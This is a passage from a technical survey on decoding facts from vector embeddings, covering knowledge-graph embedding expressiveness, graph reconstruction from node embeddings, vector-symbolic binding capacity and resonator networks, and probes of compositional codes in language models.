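Ranking is slightly easier. In two dimensions, the three individuals can form a triangle, where each of them comes first for some query. In one dimension, whoever lies between the other two can never come first. But even from a perfect ranking, we could not tell that nobody has Cara as a mother, because somebody always comes first.

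Badreddine and colleagues prove the general result that a dot-product model needs at least $n$ dimensions to represent every pattern of true and false answers over $n$ individuals, and at least $n-1$ to represent every ranking.

### Fully expressive models

One fully expressive model (able to represent any set of facts, given enough dimensions) is ComplEx, which Trouillon, Dance and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Completion via Complex Tensor Factorization*, describe and analyse. Its vectors contain complex numbers, and its score is

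$$f_r(s,o) = \mathrm{Re}\Big(\sum_k w_{rk}\,e_{sk}\,\bar e_{ok}\Big),$$

where Re keeps the real part and the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. Without the bar, swapping the two individuals would never change the score, so the model could not tell motherOf(Ann, Bob) from motherOf(Bob, Ann). With it, a relation whose vector is real is still symmetric, which suits "married to". A relation whose vector is purely imaginary changes the sign of its score when the individuals swap places, which suits "older than".

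The proof of full expressiveness starts with one relation. Let $X$ be the $n \times n$ table of desired scores. The matrix $Z = X + iX^{\top}$ has real part $X$ and is *normal*, meaning that it commutes with its conjugate transpose. A standard theorem then gives $Z = EWE^*$, where $W$ is zero off its diagonal. The rows of $E$ become the vectors of the individuals and the diagonal of $W$ becomes the vector of the relation, all with $n$ dimensions. For $m$ relations, Trouillon and colleagues repeat this $m$ times and place the results side by side. Each relation's vector is zero outside its own block, and every vector has $nm$ dimensions.

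For FB15k-237 that comes to about 3.4 million dimensions. The individuals' vectors would then together contain $n^2m$ complex numbers, one for every possible fact, so this embedding is no smaller than a complete table of which facts are true. Trouillon and colleagues expect real data to need far fewer dimensions, because only the signs of the scores have to be right and because different relations can share dimensions.

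### Why real knowledge bases need less

The smallest number of dimensions in which dot products can give every entry of a table the right sign is its *sign rank*. It can be tiny even for a large table. Take "married to" in a population where everybody has one spouse. Give each person a different whole number $t$ and the vector $(1, t, t^2)$. For somebody whose spouse has the number $p$, use the query vector $(\tfrac12 - p^2,\ 2p,\ -1)$. The dot product is

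$$\tfrac12 - p^2 + 2pt - t^2 = \tfrac12 - (p-t)^2 ,$$

which is positive only if $t = p$. Three dimensions are therefore enough for any number of couples. ComplEx, which has to use related vectors for a person as subject and as object, needs at most six.

The same trick works for queries with several answers. A query with $c$ answers needs a polynomial that is positive at $c$ of the whole numbers and negative at the rest. Such a polynomial has to cross zero at most $2c$ times, so it can have degree $2c$ and therefore $2c+1$ coefficients, which become the query vector. If no query has more than $c$ answers, $2c+1$ dimensions are enough for the whole knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues calculated this for four knowledge bases, counting queries in both directions:

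| Knowledge base | Individuals | Most answers to one query | Sufficient dimensions | After renumbering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

The last column comes from giving neighbouring numbers to individuals that tend to answer the same queries, which reduces crossings. Even smaller embeddings may exist, but computing the exact sign rank is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient way to check whether they do.

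These constructions also assume exact arithmetic. In the marriage example, $t^2$ becomes too large after person 4,096 for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent every whole number exactly. The problem would be far worse for polynomials of degree 1,184. Badreddine and colleagues add that training has difficulty reaching solutions of this kind because they usually occupy narrow regions of the parameter space.

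They also tested whether the limit matters in practice by replacing the dot-product output with a weighted average of four sets of probabilities, each computed from its own dot products. The average can represent patterns that a single dot product can't. With embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank) rose by 0.021 to 0.035 on the three larger knowledge bases and by only 0.002 on FB15k-237. The theory predicts this difference, but the scores are for held-out facts, so they don't measure how many training facts could be decoded.

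### Training for exact recovery

An ordinary graph, such as a network of friends, is a knowledge base with a single relation, and researchers have studied the exact recovery of such graphs in more detail. Early results were discouraging. Seshadhri and Stolman (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, proved that dot-product embeddings need almost as many dimensions as there are nodes to produce graphs that, like most social networks, have few links per node but many triangles.

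Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues (2020) found in *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* that the result depends on giving each node only one vector. With two vectors per node, one for each end of a link, three dimensions can produce a graph of separate groups in which every node links to every other. Such a graph has as many triangles as its number of links per node allows. They trained two-vector embeddings on 11 real graphs, with a loss that penalises every false link and every missing one. They recovered all 11 graphs without error from embeddings with 16 to 128 dimensions.

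Nakis, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *How Low Can You Go?*, replaced the dot product with a distance, so that two nodes are linked if their vectors lie within a fixed radius of each other. They recovered Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, from six dimensions. A network of 334,863 Amazon products took 13 dimensions, and the Pennsylvania road network, with about a million nodes, took 16.

An embedding with few dimensions can still take up many bits, though. Cora has about 5,280 links, and a list of them could be compressed to around 57,000 bits. Its six-dimensional embedding has two vectors per paper, which take up about a million bits if each number has 32, or about 18 times as many as the compressed list.

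On Cora, training also failed to find a solution that exists. Nakis and colleagues prove that a graph with an exact distance embedding in $D$ dimensions has an exact dot-product embedding in at most $D+2$. Cora must therefore have an exact dot-product embedding in eight dimensions, but the lowest-dimensional one found in five searches had nine. Nakis and colleagues suggest that training got stuck in local minima, arrangements that no small change improves.

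In initial experiments, Chanpuriya and colleagues also found that their exact embeddings did poorly when used to classify nodes, which suggests that exact recovery may make an embedding less useful for other tasks. They point out that an embedding with enough dimensions can fit any graph with few links per node, whatever its structure, so a perfect fit may be overfitting.

### Rebuilding graphs from ordinary embeddings

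People mostly train embeddings for prediction, not for exact recovery. Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *DeepWalking Backwards*, asked what can be recovered from those. They chose a variant of DeepWalk, a popular method that follows random walks through a graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often occur close together on them. The variant, NetMF, replaces the sampled walks with a formula:

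$$M_T = \log\Big(\max\Big(1,\ \frac{v}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T}(D^{-1}A)^r D^{-1}\Big)\Big).$$

Here $A$ is the table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, $D$ holds each node's number of links, and $v$ is the sum of those numbers. Each entry of $M_T$ measures how much more often two nodes occur within $T$ steps of each other than they would by chance. The embedding stores the best approximation of $M_T$ possible in $k$ dimensions.

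They prove that $A$ can be recovered exactly when the embedding has as many dimensions as the graph has nodes, the walks have unlimited length, $v$ is known, and $A$ has full rank. In practice $T$ is often 10 and $k$ is 128 or 256, and a decoder based on the proof did badly. A second decoder worked much better. It starts with a guess at the probability of every link, computes $M_T$ from those probabilities, compares the result with the embedding, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the difference. After up to 500 rounds, it draws a definite graph from the probabilities. It needs the number of links and the details of how the embedding was made.

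Chanpuriya and colleagues ran it on six real networks with 986 to 10,617 nodes:

| Property | How well it survived |
|---|---|
| Individual links | Badly with few dimensions, then better up to a point |
| Number of triangles | Often very badly with few dimensions |
| Average path length | Fairly well throughout |
| Communities | Well, with negligible error above 128 dimensions, and sometimes more sharply separated than in the original |

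With few dimensions, the relative error in the table of links was often close to 1. Because the two graphs have about the same number of links, an error of 1 means that about half of the recovered links are wrong.

A better decoder would probably not have helped much, because the recovered graphs had nearly the same embeddings as the originals despite having different links. Any decoder that tolerates small errors therefore cannot distinguish the two. Embeddings computed from the recovered link probabilities worked almost as well as the original ones for classifying nodes, so this task evidently didn't depend on the missing links.

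Later work found that the amount lost depends on the method. Zhang, Weng and Wang (2024), in *Towards Deeper Understanding of PPR-based Embedding Approaches*, inverted embeddings based on personalised PageRank, which measures how likely a random walk from one node is to stop at another. On all six graphs, they recovered links, path lengths and communities more accurately than the DeepWalk decoder did. Exact recovery again required full rank, and some links were still wrong at the dimensions they tested, 16 to 256. *Finding MNEMON* (2022) reports recovering graphs "with decent accuracy" from the node vectors alone, so a decoder may not need to know how the embedding was made.

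Communities, by contrast, can be recovered from very few dimensions. In *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024), a single dimension was enough to separate three communities in an artificial graph of 600 nodes. Similarly, the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that when one vector represents a whole graph, the graph's size, density and approximate shape can be inferred, but individual links may be lost.

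In a knowledge base, individual facts matter more than communities. An embedding that preserved only communities would place Ann, Bob and Cara close together, which helps to predict that they are related but might not show which of them is whose mother. The graphs in the DeepWalk experiments also had only one kind of link and no directions, so an embedding of a knowledge base has more information to preserve.

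### Good predictions without the hierarchy

General axioms can disappear too, even from an embedding that makes excellent predictions. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf found an example when they tested CatE, their method that represents "is a kind of" as an order on vectors. The task was to predict which proteins interact in yeast. The training data contained known interactions, axioms stating what each protein does, and the Gene Ontology, which arranges those functions in a hierarchy. The hierarchy is meant to serve as background knowledge for the predictions.

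CatE did not beat two region-based methods, ELEm and Box²EL, at this task. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf therefore checked whether the three embeddings had retained the hierarchy. They used a reasoner to derive every axiom of the form C ⊑ D that follows from the ontology, and tested how highly each embedding ranked the correct D. This was a test of decoding, because every test axiom followed from the training data.

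The table gives AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Interactions: AUC | Interactions: in top ten | Hierarchy: AUC | Hierarchy: in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEm | 0.95 | 25% | 0.53 | 0% |
| Box²EL | 0.97 | 43% | 0.54 | 0% |
| CatE | 0.96 | 18% | 0.82 | 28% |

Box²EL predicted interactions best, yet hardly any of the hierarchy could be read from its embedding. CatE had the fewest correct answers in the top ten for interactions but did far better on the hierarchy. It still ranked 72% of the correct concepts outside the top 100.

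Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf attribute the failure to missing *negative samples*, the false statements that training pushes towards low scores. ELEm and Box²EL used them only for interactions. For an axiom such as Parent ⊑ Person, the loss penalised a Parent region that extended outside the Person region, but not a Person region that lay inside the Parent region. The easiest way to minimise this loss is to give all concepts the same region. Every axiom of the hierarchy, true or false, then holds perfectly, so a ranking cannot separate the true ones from the false ones. CatE uses negative samples for every kind of link in its network.

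This explanation fits the near-chance scores, but Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf didn't confirm it by retraining the two methods on the yeast data with more negative samples. A separate experiment on predicting missing Gene Ontology axioms gives it some indirect support. ELEm reached an AUC of 0.92 and Box²EL 0.85, so their geometry can represent at least a rough version of the hierarchy. This suggests that the training caused the loss.

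The embeddings may have predicted interactions from the known interactions and the proteins' listed functions, without using the hierarchy. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf conclude that success at this task does not show that an embedding uses its background knowledge. Checking only that the true axioms hold would not have exposed the problem either. False axioms also have to be tested, because an embedding that gives all concepts the same region passes a check of the true ones.

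## Composed vectors: binding, unbinding and the limits of storage

Whether a fact can be read back from a trained embedding depends on how the training went. Decoding is more predictable in vector-symbolic architectures, because a designer chooses the operation that builds a vector together with the one that takes it apart.

### Composition without visible parts

The written fact "Ann has child Bob" contains the word "Ann", but a vector for the same fact usually has no stretch of numbers that is Ann's vector. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn used this kind of difference to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anybody who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Representations with movable parts, like sentences, would explain this. In their view, networks have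 no such parts unless they merely implement a symbol system.

Van Gelder replied in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), and in a longer article in 1990, that a code can be compositional without containing its parts. Written sentences have *concatenative* compositionality because the whole contains the words side by side. *Functional* compositionality requires only general, reliable processes that build the code of a whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole. The numbering of all knowledge bases is compositional in this functional sense. A program can recover every statement about Ann from such a number, even though no digit in it stands for her.

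In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991), Fodor and McLaughlin raised two objections, mainly to the tensor products of the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. First, writing a sentence requires writing its words, so the words are there to affect what happens next. But the vector for a whole can occur without the vectors for its parts, and those absent vectors can't cause anything. Second, systematic behaviour must follow from a network's architecture as a matter of law, rather than merely be possible.

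The first objection looks weak because, in all the codes below, Ann contributes a definite vector to a sum. Changing that vector changes the sum by a known amount, and so changes the behaviour of whatever reads the sum. Networks can also compute on such sums without unpacking them. The second objection has more force. An operation that can encode motherOf(Ann, Bob) can also encode motherOf(Bob, Ann), but no law makes a network use such an operation. Requiring such a law is a severe demand, though. Hadley doubts that any connectionist system of the time would have fared better than Smolensky's if the argument were right. A symbolic program can also fail to meet the demand, since a programmer can write one that accepts the first fact and rejects the second.

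Decoding needs only van Gelder's condition, so the practical question is how reliable the processes are.

### Exact unbinding with tensor products

Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, give every role a vector $\mathbf{r}$ and every filler a vector $\mathbf{f}$. Binding multiplies each number of the filler by each number of the role, which gives a table, and the tables for all the pairs are added:

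$$T = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\,\mathbf{r}_i^{\top}.$$

For "Ann has child Bob", let the parent role be (1, 0) and the child role (1, 1), and let Ann be (1, 2, 0) and Bob (0, 1, 3). Then

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}(1,\,0)+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\3\end{pmatrix}(1,\,1)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the parent, we need an *unbinding vector* whose dot product is 1 with the parent role and 0 with the child role, which here is (1, −1). Taking its dot product with each row of the table gives (1 − 0, 3 − 1, 3 − 3) = (1, 2, 0), which is Ann. The unbinding vector for the child role is (0, 1), and it returns (0, 1, 3), which is Bob. Simply adding the two name vectors would give (1, 3, 3) whichever person was the parent.

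The general argument takes one line, which Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*, set out:

$$T\mathbf{u}_j=\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\,(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)=\mathbf{f}_j .$$

Unbinding recovers the filler exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This holds however many roles are in use.

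The drawback is that the tables get large. A filler with 1,000 numbers and a role with 10 make a table of 10,000. If that table then fills a role in a larger structure, the result has 100,000 numbers, and every further level multiplies the size by ten.

### Compressed codes and clean-up

Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations*, from 1991, keep every vector at the same length. They replace the table by a circular convolution,

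$$[\mathbf{a}\circledast\mathbf{b}]_m=\sum_n a_n\,b_{m-n},$$

where positions that run off one end come back at the other. This adds up the table along its diagonals, so $N^2$ products shrink to $N$ numbers. Some information has to go, and unbinding returns the filler plus noise.

Bipolar vectors, whose entries are all +1 or −1, are simpler to work through by hand. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (Frady, Kent and colleagues, 2020) uses random bipolar vectors and binds them by multiplying coordinate by coordinate, written ⊙. Each vector is its own inverse, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, so multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding.

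Real codes have thousands of coordinates, but eight are enough to show the steps for "Ann has child Bob":

| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| parent | + + − + − − + − |
| Ann | − + + + + − − + |
| parent ⊙ Ann | − + − + − + − − |
| child | + − + + − + − − |
| Bob | + + − − + + − + |
| child ⊙ Bob | + − − − − + + − |
| Sum of the two pairs | 0 0 −2 0 −2 2 0 −2 |
| Sum ⊙ child | 0 0 −2 0 2 2 0 2 |

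The last row should match Bob's vector, but four of its coordinates are zero because Ann's pair cancelled them. Clean-up compares the row with each vector in the codebook by taking their dot product. The result is 0 for Ann's vector, 8 for Bob's, and 4 for Cara's if hers is + − − + − + + +. Bob's is the highest, so the decoder returns his stored vector, which has no noise. Cara's score of 4 comes from chance agreement between signs, and such agreement limits how much one vector can store.

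### How many pairs fit

Suppose a vector holds $k$ pairs in $N$ dimensions, and all the role and filler vectors are random. Unbinding with the first role gives

$$\mathbf{r}_1\odot\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{r}_i\odot\mathbf{f}_i=\mathbf{f}_1+\sum_{i=2}^{k}\mathbf{r}_1\odot\mathbf{r}_i\odot\mathbf{f}_i .$$

The last sum consists of $k-1$ vectors that look random to the codebook. The chance of a wrong answer follows in four steps:

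1. The dot product of two unrelated bipolar vectors adds up $N$ random signs, so it averages 0 with a variance of $N$.
2. The right filler scores $N$ for matching itself, plus $k-1$ such noise terms.
3. A wrong name has no match, so its score consists of $k$ noise terms.
4. The right filler's lead therefore averages $N$, and its variance is $(k-1)N+kN=(2k-1)N$.

Measured in standard deviations, the lead is

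$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{(2k-1)N}}=\sqrt{\frac{N}{2k-1}} .$$

For large $N$ the noise is close to a normal distribution, which gives the chance that a particular wrong name overtakes the right one. Multiplying by the number of wrong names gives the expected number of false matches. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 names:

| Pairs in the vector | Lead, in standard deviations | Expected false matches per lookup |
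|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | practically none |
| 20 | 5.1 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12 |

Decoding is safe with five pairs but not with fifty. Still, the figure of 0.7 overstates the error rate for fifty pairs, because false matches cluster: when the right filler scores low, several wrong names can outscore it at once. Allowing for this, about one lookup in eight goes wrong, so decoding all fifty fillers should produce about six errors.

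We can also turn the formula round. To keep the expected false matches below $\varepsilon$ with $M$ names, it is enough to have

$$N\ge 2(2k-1)\ln\frac{M}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With 1,000 names and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, fifty pairs need about 2,140 dimensions. Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the dimensions needed, whereas adding names increases them only logarithmically. These estimates assume that the codebook is random and that the decoder still has it. If Ann's and Bob's vectors resemble each other, as trained vectors for similar people tend to, the lead of one over the other shrinks.

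### When no factor is known

Adding role-filler pairs works for one fact but not for two. The facts hasChild(Ann, Bob) and hasChild(Bob, Cara) contribute four pairs: Ann as parent, Bob as child, Bob as parent and Cara as child. The facts hasChild(Ann, Cara) and hasChild(Bob, Bob) contribute the same four pairs. The sums are therefore identical, and even exact unbinding can't recover which parent goes with which child. OWL2Vec\* loses the grouping of its edges in the same way.

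The cure is to bind each fact into a single product before adding:

$$\textbf{hasChild}\odot\textbf{Ann}\odot\rho(\textbf{Bob}),$$

where $\rho$ shifts every coordinate along by one place. Without the shift, the product would be the same for hasChild(Bob, Ann), because the order of multiplication makes no difference. To ask for Ann's child, a decoder multiplies the whole sum by the hasChild and Ann vectors, undoes the shift and cleans up.

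The capacity formula still applies, with $k$ now the number of facts, and it rules out storing a large knowledge base in one vector. For the roughly 300,000 facts in FB15k-237, the vector would need about 16 million dimensions to keep expected false matches to at most 0.01 per question. Even at one bit per dimension, that is more than the roughly 11 million bits needed for a plain list of the facts at 36 bits each. Composed vectors suit single facts and small structures, and a large collection should be spread over many vectors.

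Products also make decoding harder when none of their factors is known. If the relation and the parent are known, one multiplication and a clean-up recover the child. With only the product, the decoder has to find all three factors at once, because the product resembles none of them and clean-up can't pick them out one by one. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2022), in *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations*, note that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors: two factors with 100 possibilities each already make 10,000. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, calculate that four such factors make 100 million combinations, and that storing all their products in 10,000 dimensions would take about 125 gigabytes.

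A *resonator network* searches through these combinations without listing them. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the product, and let the matrices $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ contain the three codebooks, with one vector per column. The network proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with an estimate for each factor that adds up the factor's whole codebook, so every possibility is present at once.
2. It multiplies $\mathbf{s}$ by the current estimates of the second and third factors, which leaves a noisy guess at the first.
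3. It compares this guess with every entry in $X$, adds the entries up again with the scores as weights, and rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1.
4. It does the same for the other factors and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing.

For the first factor, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}\leftarrow \operatorname{sgn}\!\big(XX^{\top}(\mathbf{s}\odot\hat{\mathbf{y}}\odot\hat{\mathbf{z}})\big).$$

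With codebooks of 100 vectors, the first product $\hat{\mathbf{y}}\odot\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ tests about 10,000 combinations at once. The resulting guess is very noisy, but a slightly better estimate of one factor reduces the noise in the next estimate.

Nobody has proved that this process must settle on the right answer, and sometimes it cycles without settling. Kent and colleagues therefore measured its capacity, which they defined as the largest number of combinations at which a network gets at least 99% of factors right in at most one step per thousand combinations. In simulations with two to seven factors, capacity grew with the square of the dimension, so doubling the length of the vectors quadrupled the number of combinations the network could handle. Its capacity was roughly a hundred times that of six standard optimisation methods. On problems with 64,000 combinations in 1,500 dimensions,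 the resonator network always found the factors eventually, while the other methods succeeded about 70% of the time.

Integer factorisation gives some independent support for the square law. Kleyko and colleagues encode each prime by its logarithm, so that binding two primes gives the vector of their product. A resonator network then factors numbers such as 603,329 into 757 × 797. The dimension they needed for 95% accuracy grew in proportion to the number of candidate primes. The number of possible pairs is the square of the number of candidates, so the number of pairs the network can search grows with the square of the dimension.

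Knowledge bases are a less favourable case than either experiment. Kent and colleagues found that capacity was highest when the codebooks were equal in size, and warn that it can fall considerably when one is 10 or 20 times as large as another. FB15k-237 has 61 times as many individuals as relations. Kent and colleagues also factored one product at a time, whereas when one fact is factored out of a sum, the other facts act as noise. A network working well below its capacity can tolerate a good deal of noise, but the noise from the other facts uses up that tolerance.

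### Do trained networks use such codes?

Training might give a network a similar code, even though nobody designs its internal vectors to be unbound. Fernandez and colleagues tested this in 2018 with S-Lang, a small formal language whose expressions bind symbols to roles. They trained an ordinary recurrent network to identify which symbol fills a given role, and it did so with high accuracy. Then they checked whether its vectors add up as composed codes should. In terms of the family example, replacing Bob with Cara as the child should change the vector by the same amount whoever the parent is. The changes were nearly identical, and the small differences between them were clearly separable from those between unrelated replacements. But the vector for two symbol-role pairs was not the sum of the vectors for each pair alone, so the network had learned something like a tensor product only among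 expressions of the same size.

In 2019, McCoy and colleagues presented a more general test, *tensor product decomposition*, and first applied it to recurrent networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) extends it to large language models under the name DISCOVER. An experimenter guesses which roles the network uses, such as positions in a list, and fits filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear map so that the tensor products approximate the network's vectors. The experimenter then replaces the network's vectors with these approximations. If the network still gives the right output, the approximations preserve the information required to produce it.

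Success on this test is informative because failure is possible. For networks that reverse lists of letters, roles defined by a letter's position from both ends of the list gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. Roles defined only by position from the left did poorly, as did a code that records the letters without their positions.

McCoy and colleagues studied the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence, and trained a separate decoder to rebuild the sentence from it. The decoder rebuilt 71% of complex sentences exactly from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It rebuilt 96% when given the tensor-product imitations instead, although it had been trained only on the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model follows a symbolic code imperfectly and that the imitation removes the imperfections.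 That is plausible, but the 71% figure is the relevant one for decoding, because the imitation is computed from the sentence itself and can restore words that the model's own vector had lost.

Their edits are evidence against Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection, because they indicate that a part can have effects of its own without occupying a separate place in the vector. To make "The economists stopped the polite tourists" behave like "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the one for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. In 98% of cases, GPT-OSS then responded as it would to the second sentence. The average success rate was 90% across 31 kinds of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

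McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model binds words to positions systematically or stores pairs such as "cats as subject" and "dogs as object" as unrelated items. They left certain pairs out when fitting the code and then tested it on them. Without systematic binding, the best strategy for $n$ missing pairs would be to assign the leftover words to the leftover positions at random, which succeeds once in $n!$ attempts. For GPT-OSS, the fitted codes did much better than that on every task except arithmetic.

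They can't show which code a model uses, however, because the method would fit any of the major vector-symbolic codes. All of these, including Plate's and the bipolar one, are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. That leaves open whether unbinding in a language model is exact or noisy, and how many pairs one of its vectors can hold.

If the fitted code is right, it should also provide a decoder. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) derive one by undoing the linear map and unbinding each role. It has the same form as a linear *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal vectors. On simple sentences made from 77 occupations and five verbs, the derived probes identified the subject, verb and object about as well as trained ones. The fitted codes captured over 90% of the variance in the vectors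 of dedicated embedding models, but for the language models Zhang and McCoy report only that the share exceeded 60%. The code is therefore enough to identify the words, but up to two fifths of the variance in the language models' vectors may have some other source.

The *Hyperdimensional Probe* works in the opposite direction, by translating a model's vectors into a known code. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, gave six language models analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". They condensed the internal vectors at the final position into one and trained a network with at least 55 million parameters to turn it into the bipolar code

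$$(\textbf{Denmark}\odot\textbf{krone})+(\textbf{Mexico}\odot\textbf{peso}).$$

Unbinding with Mexico and cleaning up against 2,996 concepts should then return "peso". On analogies in a different wording, the probe found the missing word 83% of the time on average. That word was the models' top next-word prediction far less often, from 8% of the time for Llama 4 Scout to 48% for OLMo-2. For mathematical analogies, such as a number and its double, the probe found no concept at all in about 90% of cases for the two models whose results Bronzini and colleagues broke down by subject.

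Clean-up rarely causes such failures. Two pairs in 4,096 dimensions give the right filler a lead of about 37 standard deviations by the formula above, or somewhat less once the sums are rounded to +1 and −1. The translation is the doubtful step, because the reworded analogies used the same word pairs as the training data. The translating network could have learned to pair Mexico with peso without finding "peso" in the language model. Bronzini and colleagues' control with shuffled input vectors shows that the probe needs real input, but recognising "Mexico" in that input would be enough. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much the probe learned on its own. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that language models bind in this way, because the bipolar code comes from the probe's training targets.

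Where a model stores the roles also affects whether they can be decoded. In three language models, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (*A Bag of Concepts?*, 2026) could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full internal vector, but not from a small subspace aligned with the model's vocabulary.

None of these experiments answers Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection. McCoy and colleagues note that networks often fail on familiar words in unfamiliar positions. For example, a network trained on sentences that use "hedgehog" only as the subject often makes mistakes when it is the object. They suggest that a network may develop composed codes only for the combinations in its training data. Unbinding could then work for all those combinations and still fail on new facts.

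## Recovering names without a codebook

The clean-up step in composed codes is a nearest-neighbour search through the codebook. The same search can be used to recover a vector's name in any embedding, trained or not, as long as the codebook is still available.

The search tolerates less error when the names are closer together. On the family's number line, Ann is at 6, Bob at 3 and Cara at −2. The decoder returns "Bob" for anything between 0.5 and 4.5, the points halfway to his neighbours. If we add a cousin, Dan, at 3.2, the upper limit drops to 3.1, and an error of just over 0.1 turns Bob into Dan. Training tends to put similar individuals close together, so a decoder is most likely to confuse them. Equivalent concepts may even share a vector, in which case the decoder can't tell them apart however precise its input is.

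The search also fails on things that have no name. The family's second axiom implies that Ann has a child who is a Person. Shifting Ann's position by the hasChild vector gives 6 − 3 = 3, which is Bob's position, so the decoder would call this child Bob, even though the knowledge base doesn't imply that. Rejecting vectors that are too far from every row would not catch the mistake, since the distance here is zero.

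One row per name may also be too few. Lorello and Lippi (2023), in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*, list two conditions for one-to-one naming. *Non-ambiguity* is the same as injectivity. *Purity* means that each thing has as few representations as possible, ideally one. They consider continuous embeddings impure and possibly ambiguous. For example, a network that encodes photographs of Ann gives each photograph its own vector, so a single row has to represent all of those vectors.

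### Geometry fixes names only up to symmetry

Now suppose that the codebook for individuals is lost. The decoder still has their vectors, the full list of facts, and the labelled regions for concepts and relations. Take a smaller family with three facts: Ann is a Parent, Ann has child Bob, and Ann has child Cara. The decoder cannot tell which vector is Bob's:

1. Swapping "Bob" and "Cara" throughout the list of facts gives the same list.
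2. Take any embedding that fits the facts, and give Bob's vector to Cara and Cara's to Bob. The new embedding fits the facts equally well.
3. Without labels, the two embeddings are the same collection of vectors.
4. The decoder therefore gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

If training starts from random vectors and treats all names alike, both versions are equally likely, so the decoder has only a 50% chance of picking the right one. With ten such children, there would be 3,628,800 equally good ways to assign the names.

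A two-dimensional picture shows the same thing. Ann is at (0, 0), Bob at (1, 1) and Cara at (1, −1), and anyone exactly one unit to the right of a person, at any height, counts as that person's child. The Parent box is a small square around Ann. Reflecting the picture across the horizontal axis swaps Bob and Cara and changes nothing else.

One more fact can break the symmetry. If Bob is also a Parent, the Parent box has to expand to include him, for instance by running from −0.5 to 1.5 in both directions. Ann and Bob are now inside it and Cara is outside, so the decoder can identify the child in the box as Bob. This works only if the box excludes Cara. A larger box containing all three would still satisfy every fact, but the decoder would again have to guess which child is Bob.

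In the original family, the people can be identified even without labels for the relations. Ann is the only person with two relations to the same person, Bob is that person, and Cara is the person Bob has the third relation to. But hasChild and motherOf each hold only between Ann and Bob, so the facts alone don't distinguish the two relations. The second axiom does, because it mentions hasChild and not motherOf. On the number line, however, both relations have the vector −3, so their vectors don't preserve this distinction.

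In general, a *symmetry* of a knowledge base is a reshuffling of its names that leaves the knowledge base unchanged, and a decoder can recover names only up to its symmetries. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, present the corresponding theorem for distances. Suppose two systems each have a vector for the same $N$ items, and we want to match the items by comparing distances within each system. The best matching $\pi$ minimises

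$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i,j}\big(D^1_{ij}-D^2_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2 ,$$

where $D^1$ and $D^2$ are the two tables of distances. If a reshuffling $\sigma$ leaves every distance in $D^1$ unchanged, then applying it before $\pi$ only changes the order of the terms in the sum. So $L(\pi\circ\sigma)=L(\pi)$, and neither a better search nor more items with the same symmetry will reveal which matching is right.

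Xu and Kanan tested this with colours. On a simulated ring of evenly spaced hues, 64 times as much searching barely improved the matching, while nine irregularly placed points were matched correctly every time. They then took 93 sets of internal vectors from 12 vision models, split the coordinates of each set in half, and matched the colours in one half to those in the other. With nine evenly spaced hues, 75% of the matchings put at least half of the colours far from their true places. With nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry, only 2% did. None of the models' vectors were exactly symmetric, so near symmetry was enough to cause most of these failures.

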